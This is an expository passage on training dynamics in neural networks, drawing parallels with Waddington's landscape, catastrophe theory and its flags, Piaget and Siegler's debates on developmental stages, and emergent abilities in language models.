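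The surface also stays fixed as long as the data and the loss function do. In an embryo, signals keep reshaping the landscape, and Sáez and colleagues point out that what is downhill at one time could be uphill at another. A training run that slows down and then turns may have passed a saddle that was there from the start, but no valley has split in the way the formula with b describes. Such a split requires something to change during the run, such as the mixture of training data. Alternatively, a researcher can follow one part of the network and treat the rest as its surroundings, which do change.

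A valley in Waddington's landscape represents one cell type among many, whereas a valley in the loss landscape is a solution for the whole network. Different valleys may contain the same solution, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (Thériault and Tantari, 2025) cites earlier findings that the local minima of large networks have a loss relatively close to the lowest possible, and that saddles are much more common than minima. So two runs that end in different valleys may have learned much the same thing, and a run that seems to have reached a valley floor may be at a saddle.

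Drawings make it easy to mistake a saddle point for a minimum. Plotted over x and y with z held at zero, the loss x² + y² − z² is a bowl with its lowest point at the origin. But training can still reduce the loss by changing z, which the plot omits. A surface plot of a model with a billion weights likewise shows only two directions.

### A network whose memories branch

Boukacem and colleagues looked for Waddington's branching in a network small enough to inspect completely. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Physical Review Research* in 2024. They used a generalized Hopfield network, which Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield developed from Hopfield's older model of memory. The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. Its hidden units are called memories, and each has one weight per pixel, so a researcher can display it as a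 picture.

To classify an image, the network compares it with every memory by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results. It divides each sum by a constant called the temperature, sets negative values to zero, and raises the result to the power n. Each memory's result then counts for or against each of the ten digits, according to weights called labels. Training adjusts both the memories and their labels.

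The power n determines how much the best match dominates. If one memory matches an image 1.5 times as well as another, its vote carries about 3.4 times the weight at n = 3 and about 190,000 times at n = 30. Many memories therefore contribute to each decision at n = 3, while the closest one determines nearly the whole decision at n = 30.

Boukacem and colleagues trained networks with 100 memories on 200 digits, 20 of each kind. At n = 3, learning was diffuse. The network at first recognized only 1s. At about epoch 370 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), it began to classify some examples of almost every digit, and all the categories then improved together. The finished memories were blends of many digits.

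At n = 30, the memories followed a branching path:

- All 100 quickly became nearly identical and looked like a 1.
- By epoch 900 they had changed together into a mixture, typically of 1 and 9. This was a saddle.
- One group then went back to looking like a 1, while the other became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 and split again.
- Later groups separated in the same way. The memories that ended as 3s and 5s were identical until epoch 1,800.

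The order was largely reproducible, though it varied somewhat with the starting weights and settings. The digits 1, 4 and 9 usually came first, followed by 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2. Memories that ended up as the same digit stayed together almost to the end, and only then came to resemble different examples of that digit.

In the loss landscape, this entire process is the path of one ball with 79,400 coordinates. Each of the 100 memories accounts for 784 of these, plus ten for its labels. The branching appears only if we treat each memory as a separate ball. The surface under each ball then changes as the others move, which Boukacem and colleagues compare to Waddington's drawing of the ropes.

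### What smaller versions explain

When trained on only 1s, 4s and 7s, the network at n = 30 split twice, first separating the 1s from the rest and then the 4s from the 7s. Boukacem and colleagues expressed every memory as a weighted sum of training images and found that each split happened near an even mixture of the digits about to separate. At n = 3, there was one general split at about epoch 300.

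This experiment also shows that a drawing can mislead. On a UMAP plot of all ten digits, the memories passed through the region of the 8s and then the region of the 9s because the mixtures looked like those digits, although the network had never seen an 8 or a 9.

For two memories and two digits, two numbers describe the approach to a split: the share α of one digit in the memories' common picture and the strength ℓ of their vote for it. Boukacem and colleagues used these numbers to calculate the resting points. For the digits 1 and 4, they found two stable points at n = 20, each dominated by one digit, only an even mixture at n = 30, and two points again at higher n. These points are stable only while the memories are identical. Memories that differ even slightly move apart, so the points are saddles in the full network. The researchers set n before each run, so the bifurcations that change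 the number of saddles occur between runs rather than during training.

The number of saddles affected what larger networks learned. Boukacem and colleagues trained 100 memories on 1s, 7s and 9s, starting them all near a 1 or all near a 7. At high temperature, with n either low or high, the starting digit usually ended up with far more memories than the other. At intermediate n, both starting points led to the same saddle and the final numbers were balanced. So n can determine whether the starting point strongly affects what the same architecture learns. Boukacem and colleagues call training canalized when the starting point has little effect, though measuring canalization properly requires deliberate disturbances.

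With n = 25, they also varied the temperature. At low temperatures the trained network had memories of all ten digits. As the temperature rose, digits disappeared in roughly the reverse of the order in which networks learn them, starting with 0 and 2, until only 1s remained. The memories had stopped at saddles they would otherwise have passed through. Boukacem and colleagues compare this to biologists keeping cells at an intermediate stage by constantly supplying the right signals. The temperature experiment is their best evidence that the saddles are more than a way of describing the pictures, because changing one setting stops development at successive forks.

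### How far the result reaches

The same network does not show the sequence of splits at n = 3, so the sequence is not a general property of gradient descent. It seems to require the steep response to the best match that the network's designers chose. Boukacem and colleagues mention that generalized Hopfield networks are mathematically related to the attention heads of transformers, but they say it is unclear whether saddles would split the same way there.

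Three of them later acknowledged that the 2023 model was too cumbersome to analyze fully. *Sandscapes* (Boukacem, Mani and Francois, 2026) replaced it with units that have no classification task. Each unit moves toward a set of fixed end states, and each end state's pull weakens as more units approach it. When the end states were the MNIST images, 400 units formed a similar tree, with 4, 7 and 9 on one branch and 3, 5, 6 and 8 on another. This suggests that attraction and crowding are enough to produce the branching.

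The simpler model also explains the order of the splits. In an idealized case with three end states, units separate along a direction only if the sharpness of the attraction, β, exceeds 2/d², where d is the distance between end states in that direction. Above this threshold, the separation time is proportional to 1/(βd²/2 − 1). With β = 0.6, units take about five times as long to separate when the distance is 2 as when it is 2.6. The most different end states therefore separate first, and similar ones share a path for longer.

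Thériault (a coauthor of the 2023 study) and Tantari found a related reason for the saddles in another network of the Hopfield family. The weights that a small network learns correspond to a saddle in a larger one. Replacing a hidden unit with two identical copies that share its influence leaves the network's output unchanged and the gradient at zero, but the copies can then move apart and lower the loss. They used this to train a narrow network first and add units as needed, which greatly reduced the computation needed. The landscape picture therefore contributed to a practical training method, although the algorithm for growing networks already existed. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) reports a tree of splits in the same kind of network on MNIST.

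The trained networks all store pictures of their inputs, and their trees all come from handwritten digits. The model in *Sandscapes* also reconstructed a realistic tree of blood cell types from the final types alone, but that result is about cells rather than training. Researchers can also calculate paths between saddles in deep linear networks, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. The sixteen attention heads of the small transformer in the previous section responded almost in unison early in training, as units on a shared trunk would. To show that they branch, a researcher would have to find that heads with similar final roles stay together longest and that groups separate in the same order across seeds.

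### Checking a landscape figure

These questions apply to any landscape, whether it shows cells or weights:

1. What are the horizontal axes? They may be two measured quantities, a projection of thousands, or nothing in particular. For a projection, check how much variation it leaves out and whether the path looks the same in the original coordinates.
2. What is the height? It could be loss, −ln P, a fitted potential or an artist's choice. If the caption does not define it, a "deep" valley has no meaning. The method matters too. *From Understanding the Development Landscape of the Canonical Fate-Switch Pair* compared two alternative ways of computing a landscape for one gene circuit, and only one reproduced the overall shape that its main method had given.
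3. What moves, and does the surface change meanwhile? Hopfield networks have two landscapes that are easy to confuse. In the cell models that Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, review, the ball is a cell's gene expression and the valleys are stored cell types, with no training involved. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025), the ball is the activity of 81 neurons, and training creates new valleys under it. In Boukacem and colleagues' study, the weights themselves move.
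4. Did someone measure the surface, fit it or draw it? For a loss landscape, measuring means computing the loss at many settings of the weights and stating which directions the plot includes. For a fitted surface, look for a prediction about data that the fit did not use. A drawn surface can suggest an experiment, but its valleys are not evidence that a training run has any.

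## Testing for sudden transitions with catastrophe theory

When a network's score rises sharply, the valley it occupied may have vanished, as in the formulas of the previous section, or the network may just have improved quickly. Calculating its resting points would show which happened, but nobody can do that for a large model. Catastrophe theory offers indirect tests, which psychologists began applying to children in the early 1990s and to a small neural network soon afterward. The debate that followed exposed most of the tests' weaknesses.

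### Thom's short list

René Thom wanted to explain how an embryo acquires its shape. *Reexamining a Geometric Theory of Biological Growth* (Gastaldo and Silverstein, 2021) describes a research program in which each new growth event, such as the development of a limb, corresponds to a bifurcation. Thom matched particular bifurcations to particular shapes, for example the "swallowtail" to the infolding of the early embryo.

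The underlying theorem concerns systems that settle at the bottom of a potential whose shape depends on a few smoothly varying conditions. A small change in the conditions usually moves the resting point only a little, but occasionally it causes a bifurcation. Thom claimed that with up to four conditions, these bifurcations take only seven typical forms, however many variables the system has. A form is typical if it persists when the potential changes slightly. The symmetrical split in the previous section is not typical when only one condition varies, because even a slight tilt of the potential changes its form.

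With one condition, the only typical form is the fold, the vanishing valley described in the previous section. A second condition adds the cusp. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, notes that the mathematician Hassler Whitney had described both by 1955, and that the list becomes infinite with more than five conditions. The theorem applies only near the bifurcation and does not help identify the variables and conditions of a real system.

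### How the cusp produces a jump

The cusp is the branching valley of the previous section with an adjustable tilt:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

Here a tilts the surface and b determines whether it can have two valleys. The state x rests where the slope is zero:

x³ − bx − a = 0

A valley is about to vanish when its curvature, 3x² − b, is zero as well as its slope. Combining the two equations gives 4b³ = 27a². There are two valleys when 4b³ is greater than 27a², and one when it is smaller.

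When b = 3, there are two valleys as long as a is between −2 and 2. Suppose a starts at −3 and slowly rises. x increases gradually within the left-hand valley, reaching −1 when a = 2. The valley then disappears, and x jumps to 2. If a now falls again, x stays in the right-hand valley until a = −2, then jumps from 1 to −2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. At a = 0, x can be either 1.73 or −1.73, depending only on its history.

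If b = −0.1, there is only one valley, whatever the value of a. Around a = 0 the state still changes up to ten times as fast as a, but it passes through every intermediate value and retraces its path when a reverses. With only a few measurements, this rapid change looks much like a jump.

Noise blurs the distinction further. A state that fluctuates strongly can cross the ridge before its valley vanishes. In the extreme case, it always occupies the deeper valley, so it switches at a = 0 in both directions and the hysteresis disappears. Catastrophe theorists call this the Maxwell convention. Under the delay convention, the state stays in its valley until the valley vanishes.

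### The dispute of the 1970s

Christopher Zeeman named catastrophe theory and did the most to popularize it. In *Scientific American* in 1976, he suggested that its most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences, which had lacked a suitable mathematical language. The following year, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications in *Nature*.

Rosser sorts the criticisms into three groups. Most of the models were purely qualitative. The quantitative ones often used arbitrary numbers. Zeeman's model of riots at Gartree prison, for example, measured "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Many models also ignored the theory's mathematical restrictions: the system must have a potential, time cannot be one of the conditions, and the seven forms are only some of the possible bifurcations. Sussmann and Zahler later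 argued in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) that the catastrophes in such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

Berry defended the theory in *Nature* (*In support of catastrophe theory*, 1977), and Zahler answered there (*Catastrophe theory reply*, 1978). Fuller defenses followed in *Behavioral Science*, including one that accused the critics of throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Rosser largely agrees. He accepts most of the criticism of the prison study, but rejects Sussmann and Zahler's argument that a surface can never be verified because some surface will fit any set of points. That objection would rule out nonlinear statistics in general. Even the critics accepted catastrophe models in physics and engineering, where known laws supply the potential.

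Neural network training meets the first requirement better than psychology does, because the loss is approximately a potential for the weights. The rule about time is harder to meet, because training steps only record the movement of x. In the cusp, a and b are conditions that someone or something varies while x settles. If the loss drops suddenly under constant data and settings, the network may only have left a saddle, which is not one of Thom's catastrophes. A proper test varies something other than training time, such as the data mixture or a penalty on large weights, and examines where training settles.

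### Eight flags

Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, proposed catastrophe theory as a source of common criteria for Jean Piaget's claim that children's thinking develops discontinuously. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, list eight such criteria, the catastrophe flags, which they took from the physicist Robert Gilmore. (Their formula has the letters a and b the other way round.)

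| Flag | In the cusp with b = 3 | A test in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | x goes from −1 to 2 as a passes 2 | Vary a setting in small steps and see whether one step accounts for most of the change |
| Bimodality | x has two stable values when a is between −2 and 2 | Train many seeds at one setting and test the scores for two clusters |
| Inaccessible region | No value between −1 and 1 is stable | Count the runs that settle between the clusters |
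| Hysteresis | x jumps up at a = 2 but down at a = −2 | Raise a setting slowly, lower it again, and compare the switching points |
| Divergence | As b rises from below zero to 3, x ends near 1.73 if a = 0.01 and near −1.73 if a = −0.01 | Raise a second setting from two nearly identical starting conditions |
| Anomalous variance | Fluctuations in x grow as a approaches 2 | Compare how much the score varies between neighboring checkpoints |
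| Divergence of linear response | A small change in a moves x farther as a approaches 2 | Make the same small change in the data at several settings |
| Critical slowing down | x takes longer to recover from a push as a approaches 2 | Disturb the weights slightly and time the recovery |

The last three flags all appear because the valley flattens before it disappears. Its curvature is 6 at a = 0, 1.16 at a = 1.9 and 0.35 at a = 1.99. A small push dies away at a rate equal to the curvature, so recovery takes about 17 times as long at a = 1.99 as at a = 0. These flags can therefore give warning of a jump.

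These flags can also appear when no jump follows. In the smooth case with b = −0.1, the curvature at a = 0 is only 0.1, so recovery there is even slower. Van der Maas and Molenaar consider these flags strong evidence because rival models of children's learning do not predict them, which is a weaker claim than that only a discontinuity can produce them. They rank bimodality and the sudden jump lowest, since a rapid but continuous improvement can produce both. They regard hysteresis and divergence as unique to catastrophe models.

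In *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, Zanone and Kelso (1992) found quantitative evidence of a loss of stability as people learned a new coordination pattern. The change was abrupt or gradual depending on how much the new pattern competed with the movements people already tended to make.

### Children, water and clay

Conservation is the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes. To test it, an experimenter pours the liquid from one of two identical glasses into a narrower one, and the child judges whether the amounts are still equal. Children who lack conservation consistently choose the glass with the higher level, so they score worse than they would by guessing. Van der Maas and Molenaar modeled this as a cusp with two conditions, the child's cognitive capacity and how misleading the visual cues are.

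To catch the change as it happened, researchers put a computerized test in the classrooms of 101 children, who took it 11 times over seven months. Thirty-one children used both conserving and nonconserving strategies during that time. The scores of 24 of these children rose sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. One child switched during a pause of roughly 30 seconds within a session.

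Van der Maas and Molenaar aligned the 24 records at the moment of change and fitted a steady trend and a step to them. The step explained nearly all the variation, and the trend added nothing significant. But they had chosen these children for their sharp rise and aligned the records on it, which favors a step. They also acknowledge that three weeks is long enough for a fast continuous improvement.

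Their evidence for anomalous variance was an odd intermediate strategy, in which children answered "equal" even when the amounts differed. Fifteen of its 27 occurrences came from the 31 children in transition, and seven of these children used it just before they began to conserve.

Hysteresis was harder to find. In a test with 65 children, an experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and finally 80 centimeters long, then shortened it through the same lengths. After each change, the child judged whether the clay weighed as much as another ball. Forty-three children were right every time. The others produced 11 cases of hysteresis or a single jump. One child showed hysteresis twice, but the two lengths at which the child's answer changed were reversed the second time. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the results inconclusive.

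### From the balance scale to a neural network

Another of Piaget's tasks led to a more direct comparison of discontinuous and gradual accounts. A child sees a balance scale, held still by a pin, with weights on pegs at various distances from the center, and predicts which side will go down. The psychologist Robert Siegler described children's answers with rules. Under Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal.

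Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, looked for five catastrophe flags in this transition. They tested 314 children aged six to ten, then another 302 with an adapted version of the test. Schapiro and McClelland (2009) give the details of the first experiment in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. To check for bimodality, Jansen and van der Maas used a short test on which children using Rule I should score one and children using Rule II should score four. About 52% of children scored one, 24% scored four, and only 13% scored two or three.

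The test for hysteresis used nine scales with equal weights. The difference in distance between the two sides increased step by step and then decreased. A child who began answering correctly at a difference of three and kept doing so down to a difference of two showed hysteresis. One who kept answering correctly to the end showed a sudden jump, and one who stopped at three followed the Maxwell convention. A control series changed only the shade of the weights. Nine children showed the sudden-jump pattern in the control series, compared with 26 in the real one, so some of the 26 were probably not responding to distance.

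Divergence did not appear. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that the other four flags strongly supported a discontinuous transition.

James McClelland had by then built a neural network that learned the same task by small adjustments to its weights, without explicit rules. The network had four hidden units, two for weight and two for distance, and its training included extra problems in which only weight mattered. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests from catastrophe theory to this network and found no evidence of stage transitions. They concluded that such networks could not reproduce what the same tests had found in children. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, reached a similar result with a statistical method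 that sorts answers into a few discrete types. The method fitted the answers of 484 schoolchildren but not those of the network. Schapiro and McClelland object that this method assumes discrete types, and that its results can depend on the constraints the researcher imposes.

They then gave the original network the 2001 test. It showed bimodality and a partly inaccessible region, but it could not show hysteresis or sudden jumps because its weights and sensitivity to distance stayed fixed throughout the test, whereas a child can change while answering.

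So they made two additions. One was random noise in the hidden units. The other was an adjustable strength of attention to weight and to distance, which changed after each answer in the direction that made the answer more definite. For example, if the outputs for "left" and "right" were 0.83 and 0.21, the network answered "left", and the adjustment moved them toward 1 and 0. The results resembled the children's:

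| Pattern in the distance series | Children (314) | Original network (560 tests) | Extended network (1,680 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Same switching point both ways (Maxwell) | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network showed the same four flags as the children, but Schapiro and McClelland deny that its change was discontinuous. In its most common "sudden jump", the network failed at a distance difference of one, succeeded at two, and then succeeded at one on the way back, which requires only a slight increase in sensitivity. This was also the most common jump among children. When the network improved on a score of one between the first and last short tests, its new score was two or three 89% of the time. For the children, this figure was 57%, so a substantial minority skipped those intermediate scores. Eleven children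 also jumped only at a difference of four or five, which the network never did.

### What the flags can still establish

The four flags together no longer justify concluding that a transition is discontinuous. Hysteresis, which Jansen and van der Maas treated as sufficient evidence of a discontinuity, occurred at nearly the same rate in a network designed to change gradually. However, the children's larger jumps remain unexplained, and Schapiro and McClelland allow that a few children may switch between explicit rules.

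The network may also be an imperfect counterexample. Its answers changed its attention, and its attention changed its later answers. Such a loop can have two attractors, like the gene that activates itself in the lens of the eye. Schapiro and McClelland inferred continuity from the small steps and did not calculate the loop's resting points, so a small bifurcation could have occurred during the test.

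The flags do not identify the mechanism either. In a rival model, presented in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003), a simulated child either retrieves the idea of distance or does not. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that this model can also produce hysteresis, sudden jumps and the Maxwell pattern, though its designers did not compare the frequencies with children's. Counting flags is therefore less informative than measuring the size of the jumps, the share of intermediate scores and the width of the hysteresis, and comparing them with a gradual model's results.

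### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers have a similar argument about language models. The models' average loss falls smoothly as they get larger, but some abilities, called emergent, seem to be absent below a certain size and present above it. Critics, led by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose, for example, that a model doing long addition must get all 40 digits of an answer right, and that its errors are independent. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it produces a perfect answer about 1.5% of the time. At 95% per digit this rises to 13%, and at 99% to 67%. The model has improved steadily, but a graph of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. On this view, a smoother measure, such as the loss on each digit, would remove the jump. The critics acknowledged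 that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in one large collection remained sudden.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that both camps had looked at too few random seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating networks that succeeded on the longer numbers from those that failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

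To check that the scoring had not caused the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained. They found the same in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions:

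- With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the required form.
- With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing.
- Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above the guessing level.

At 10% the clusters also appeared in the loss, and Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with one peak, rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had only one peak, so the clusters were not a general effect of randomness in training. This is strong evidence against the claim that better metrics always make sudden abilities disappear, but less direct evidence about training from scratch, because randomizing two layers leaves most of the model's earlier learning in place.

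Even a continuous metric can produce misleading clusters. If an underlying skill varies across seeds in a single bell curve, but the score depends on it through a steep S-shaped curve, most seeds score near the top or the bottom, forming two clusters. It helps to check several metrics, as Zhao and colleagues did, and to look for differences in what the networks have learned.

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule about sentence structure and a cruder rule about word order, so the researchers used new sentences to test which rule each network had learned. Networks with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100% by applying the structural rule, but some scored 0%. Those zeros are probably not an artifact of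 scoring, since they are what the word-order rule would produce.

In the addition task, the second cluster appeared abruptly once networks had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most seeds succeeded. This could be a new valley opening, as in a fold. But a network with too few layers may be unable to represent the solution, and networks of different sizes do not share a landscape. Researchers also cannot test for hysteresis by varying size unless they find a way to enlarge a trained network and shrink it again, whereas changes to the data mixture are easier to reverse.

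### Reversing a change during training

A network with three weights is enough to show that gradient descent can produce real hysteresis. The network multiplies its input by each weight in turn, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Let all three weights equal w, and add a penalty of strength λ on large weights:

L = (1 − w³)²/2 + 3λw²/2

Training can settle at w = 0 or at the larger solution of λ = w − w⁴. At λ = 0.2, a network at the larger solution returns 78% of its input. If λ rises above about 0.47, this solution disappears and the weights shrink to zero. They stay at zero when λ returns to 0.2, because w = 0 is a local minimum of the loss for every positive λ.

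*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar pair of solutions in larger networks, one useful and one with all weights at zero. Networks trained from scratch at each penalty strength lost the useful solution at a weaker penalty than a network that kept its weights as the penalty changed. Near the transition, only some of the networks trained from scratch found the useful solution. These results are good evidence that two valleys coexist, although comparing fresh with continued networks is not the same as raising the penalty and then lowering it.

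Not all networks show hysteresis. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) used networks to reconstruct flames from laser measurements, and one setting controlled a penalty in the loss. The researchers trained ten networks for each condition, starting with the setting 100 times too low in some cases and 100 times too high in others, and changed it halfway through training. Both groups quickly joined the path of networks trained at the final setting throughout.

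Hysteresis, a lasting effect of history, can also have other causes. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports hysteresis in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Models that spent 200 steps at a setting of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12 on logic, compared with +0.29 for models that spent only 200 steps at 0.01. The first group scored lower in all five seeds (p = 0.032 on a paired t-test). But it had trained for twice as long, so the extra steps might explain the lower score.

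*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) controls for this. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, trained on two datasets in opposite orders, and then trained on the same batches of a third. Their internal differences persisted after 10,000 shared updates. The study explicitly, and rightly, avoids a general claim of hysteresis, because two networks can settle at different points on the flat floor of one valley without a bifurcation.

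In a small enough network, researchers can calculate the resting points directly instead of relying on catastrophe flags. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* did this for a network of 81 neurons. The network first stored a memory from one set of data, and training switched to another set at time 6,000. At about time 6,065, the memory's attractor collided with a saddle and disappeared. Training acts as a condition in Thom's sense here because the neurons' activity settles quickly while the weights change slowly. A transformer computes its output in a single pass, so it has no comparable settling activity.

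The grammar task would suit a full reversal test on a transformer. A researcher could start with no sentences that favor the structural rule, raise their share to 20% one percentage point at a time, and then lower it the same way, waiting at each step until the score stops changing. The learning rate should stay constant. Most training schedules reduce it toward zero, and a network whose weights can barely change will keep its old behavior for that reason alone. Comparison networks should train for the same number of steps on a fixed mixture of sentences.

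The researcher should then repeat the whole sequence at half the speed, because any system that responds slowly will switch late in both directions. If the gap between the upward and downward paths shrinks in proportion to the speed, it is only a lag. For example, take a state with a single valley that follows a according to dx/dt = a − x. If a rises at 0.1 per unit of time, x trails it by 0.1, and x trails by the same amount when a falls at that rate. Halving the speed halves the gap between the two paths. In the cusp with b = 3 and no noise, the switching points stay about 4 apart however slowly a changes. Random batches make the comparison less exact, since a slower sequence gives the network more chances to cross the ridge early.

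## Telling stages from overlapping waves

Catastrophe flags apply to one transition at a time. A training run can contain several sudden changes that overlap, or slow changes that follow one another, so finding a jump does not show that the run has stages. Psychologists faced the same problem when studying children, and Siegler's overlapping waves theory gives researchers a specific alternative to stages that they can test.

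### Piaget's stages and children's sums

A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes Piaget's stages as qualitatively distinct, broadly applicable and separated only by brief transitions. A child's development can lack any one of these features. The child might get faster at a task without thinking about it in a new way, change on one task but not on others, or spend years between two ways of thinking. Piaget also expected all children to go through the stages in the same order.

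For about 15 years, most psychologists accepted that first and second graders add small numbers by a single method, the min strategy. To solve 3 + 6, a child starts at 6 and counts "7, 8, 9". If children add this way, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and they did, in both Europe and North America. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler timed children and also asked them how they had solved each problem. They described five approaches, most children used at least three, and the min strategy accounted for only 36% of trials. On those trials, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times. On the others it never explained as much as 40%, which is good evidence that the children described their methods accurately. The averaged data had fitted a single-strategy model even though children used other approaches on nearly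 two thirds of trials.

To observe the change itself, Siegler and Eric Jenkins chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy and gave them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered it, some within five sessions and others after the 25th. Some said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. The researchers also introduced problems like 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one. Within two sessions, use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting, but the children still used older methods on about a third of those trials.

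Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model* describes the general pattern, in which children of any age use several strategies and, with experience, rely more on the advanced ones and discover new ones. Siegler's computer simulation shows how this can happen without any overall reorganization. It picks each strategy with a probability proportional to that strategy's record of speed and accuracy, both in general and on the problem at hand. On 9 + 1, the min strategy needs a tenth as many counts as counting from one. On 5 + 5 it needs half as many, and each count is harder for a young child, so counting from one survives longer there. Every correct answer also strengthens the link in memory between the problem and its answer, so accurate counting leads to recall replacing counting.

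Children do sometimes improve abruptly. In *Learning in Waves*, Bower describes third and fourth graders learning to solve problems like 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. Most improved haltingly. The sudden improvements came mainly from children who had started with only one or two strategies and had been taught a specific procedure, and these children later did much worse on similar multiplication problems. Bower also reports Siegler's summary of about 50 such studies, in which learning was usually gradual and included returns to older methods. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) fitted a statistical model of overlapping waves to the strategies children use in multiplication.

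These studies are strong evidence against brief transitions and against the idea that learners use only one way of thinking at a time. They are weaker evidence about how many kinds of problem a change affects, because a study that follows one kind for a few weeks cannot detect a slow change across many.

### One equation that gives both patterns

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli studied deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. These networks have several layers of weights but only multiply by those weights and add the results, so they can represent only straight-line relationships. Their learning is still complicated because their output depends on the product of the layers.

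What a network learns first depends on the strength of the patterns in its data. For example, a dataset might list three properties each for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the canary and salmon move, the oak and rose have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary and swimming for the salmon. A singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns. The pattern shared by all four items has a strength of √7 (about 2.65), the contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), and the contrast within each pair has a strength of 1.

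In a network with two layers, let a and b be the weights that carry one of these patterns, so that the network has learned it to the extent u = ab. The loss for a pattern of strength s is (s − ab)²/2. If a and b start out equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/T

where T is shorter for higher learning rates. The solution, starting from u₀, is

u(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/u₀)

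When u is near zero, so is its rate of change, and the pattern waits at a saddle before it rises. With T = 1, the times at which three patterns pass from 10% to 90% of their full strength are:

| Strength of pattern | Small starting weights (u₀ = 0.001) | Larger starting weights (u₀ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 0.19 to 1.29 |
| 1 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 0 to 2.20 |

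With small starting weights the patterns arrive almost one at a time, as in stages, but with larger ones all three are rising between times 0.19 and 0.73, as in waves. Each pattern rises equally steeply in both columns, with the strongest taking 0.55 units of time and the weakest 2.20. Smaller starting weights only delay the rises, especially those of the weaker patterns. So we cannot tell from the steepness of a single learning curve whether a run has stages.

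The spacing of the strengths also matters. With the small starting weights, a fourth pattern of strength 3.8 would rise between times 0.80 and 1.37, almost together with the strongest. The same equation would therefore produce a smooth loss curve for a dataset with thousands of closely spaced strengths. In a network with one layer, where du/dt = (s − u)/T, every pattern starts to rise immediately.

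*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies this mathematics to children's concepts. The theory reproduces the tendency to learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, and it predicts temporary false beliefs along the way. In the example above, a network that has learned only the pattern common to all four items would give the canary a score of 0.25 for swimming, which is their average. The score rises to 0.5, the average for animals, once the network separates animals from plants, and falls to zero only when it distinguishes the canary from the salmon. A mistaken belief can therefore rise and fall like one of Siegler's strategies, even though the patterns in a linear network only accumulate.

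In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland moved closer to language models by training a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". It first learned which words can follow "can", whatever the animal, and then more slowly learned to take the animal into account. Information about "can" passes through two weight matrices to reach the output, while information about "robin" passes through four. Each matrix roughly halves a signal at the start of training, so the signal along the longer route begins much weaker. As with u₀, this weaker start may partly explain the delay. Jones and McClelland call the two periods consecutive phases, though the loss declines gradually during the second.

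### Finding boundaries in a language model's training

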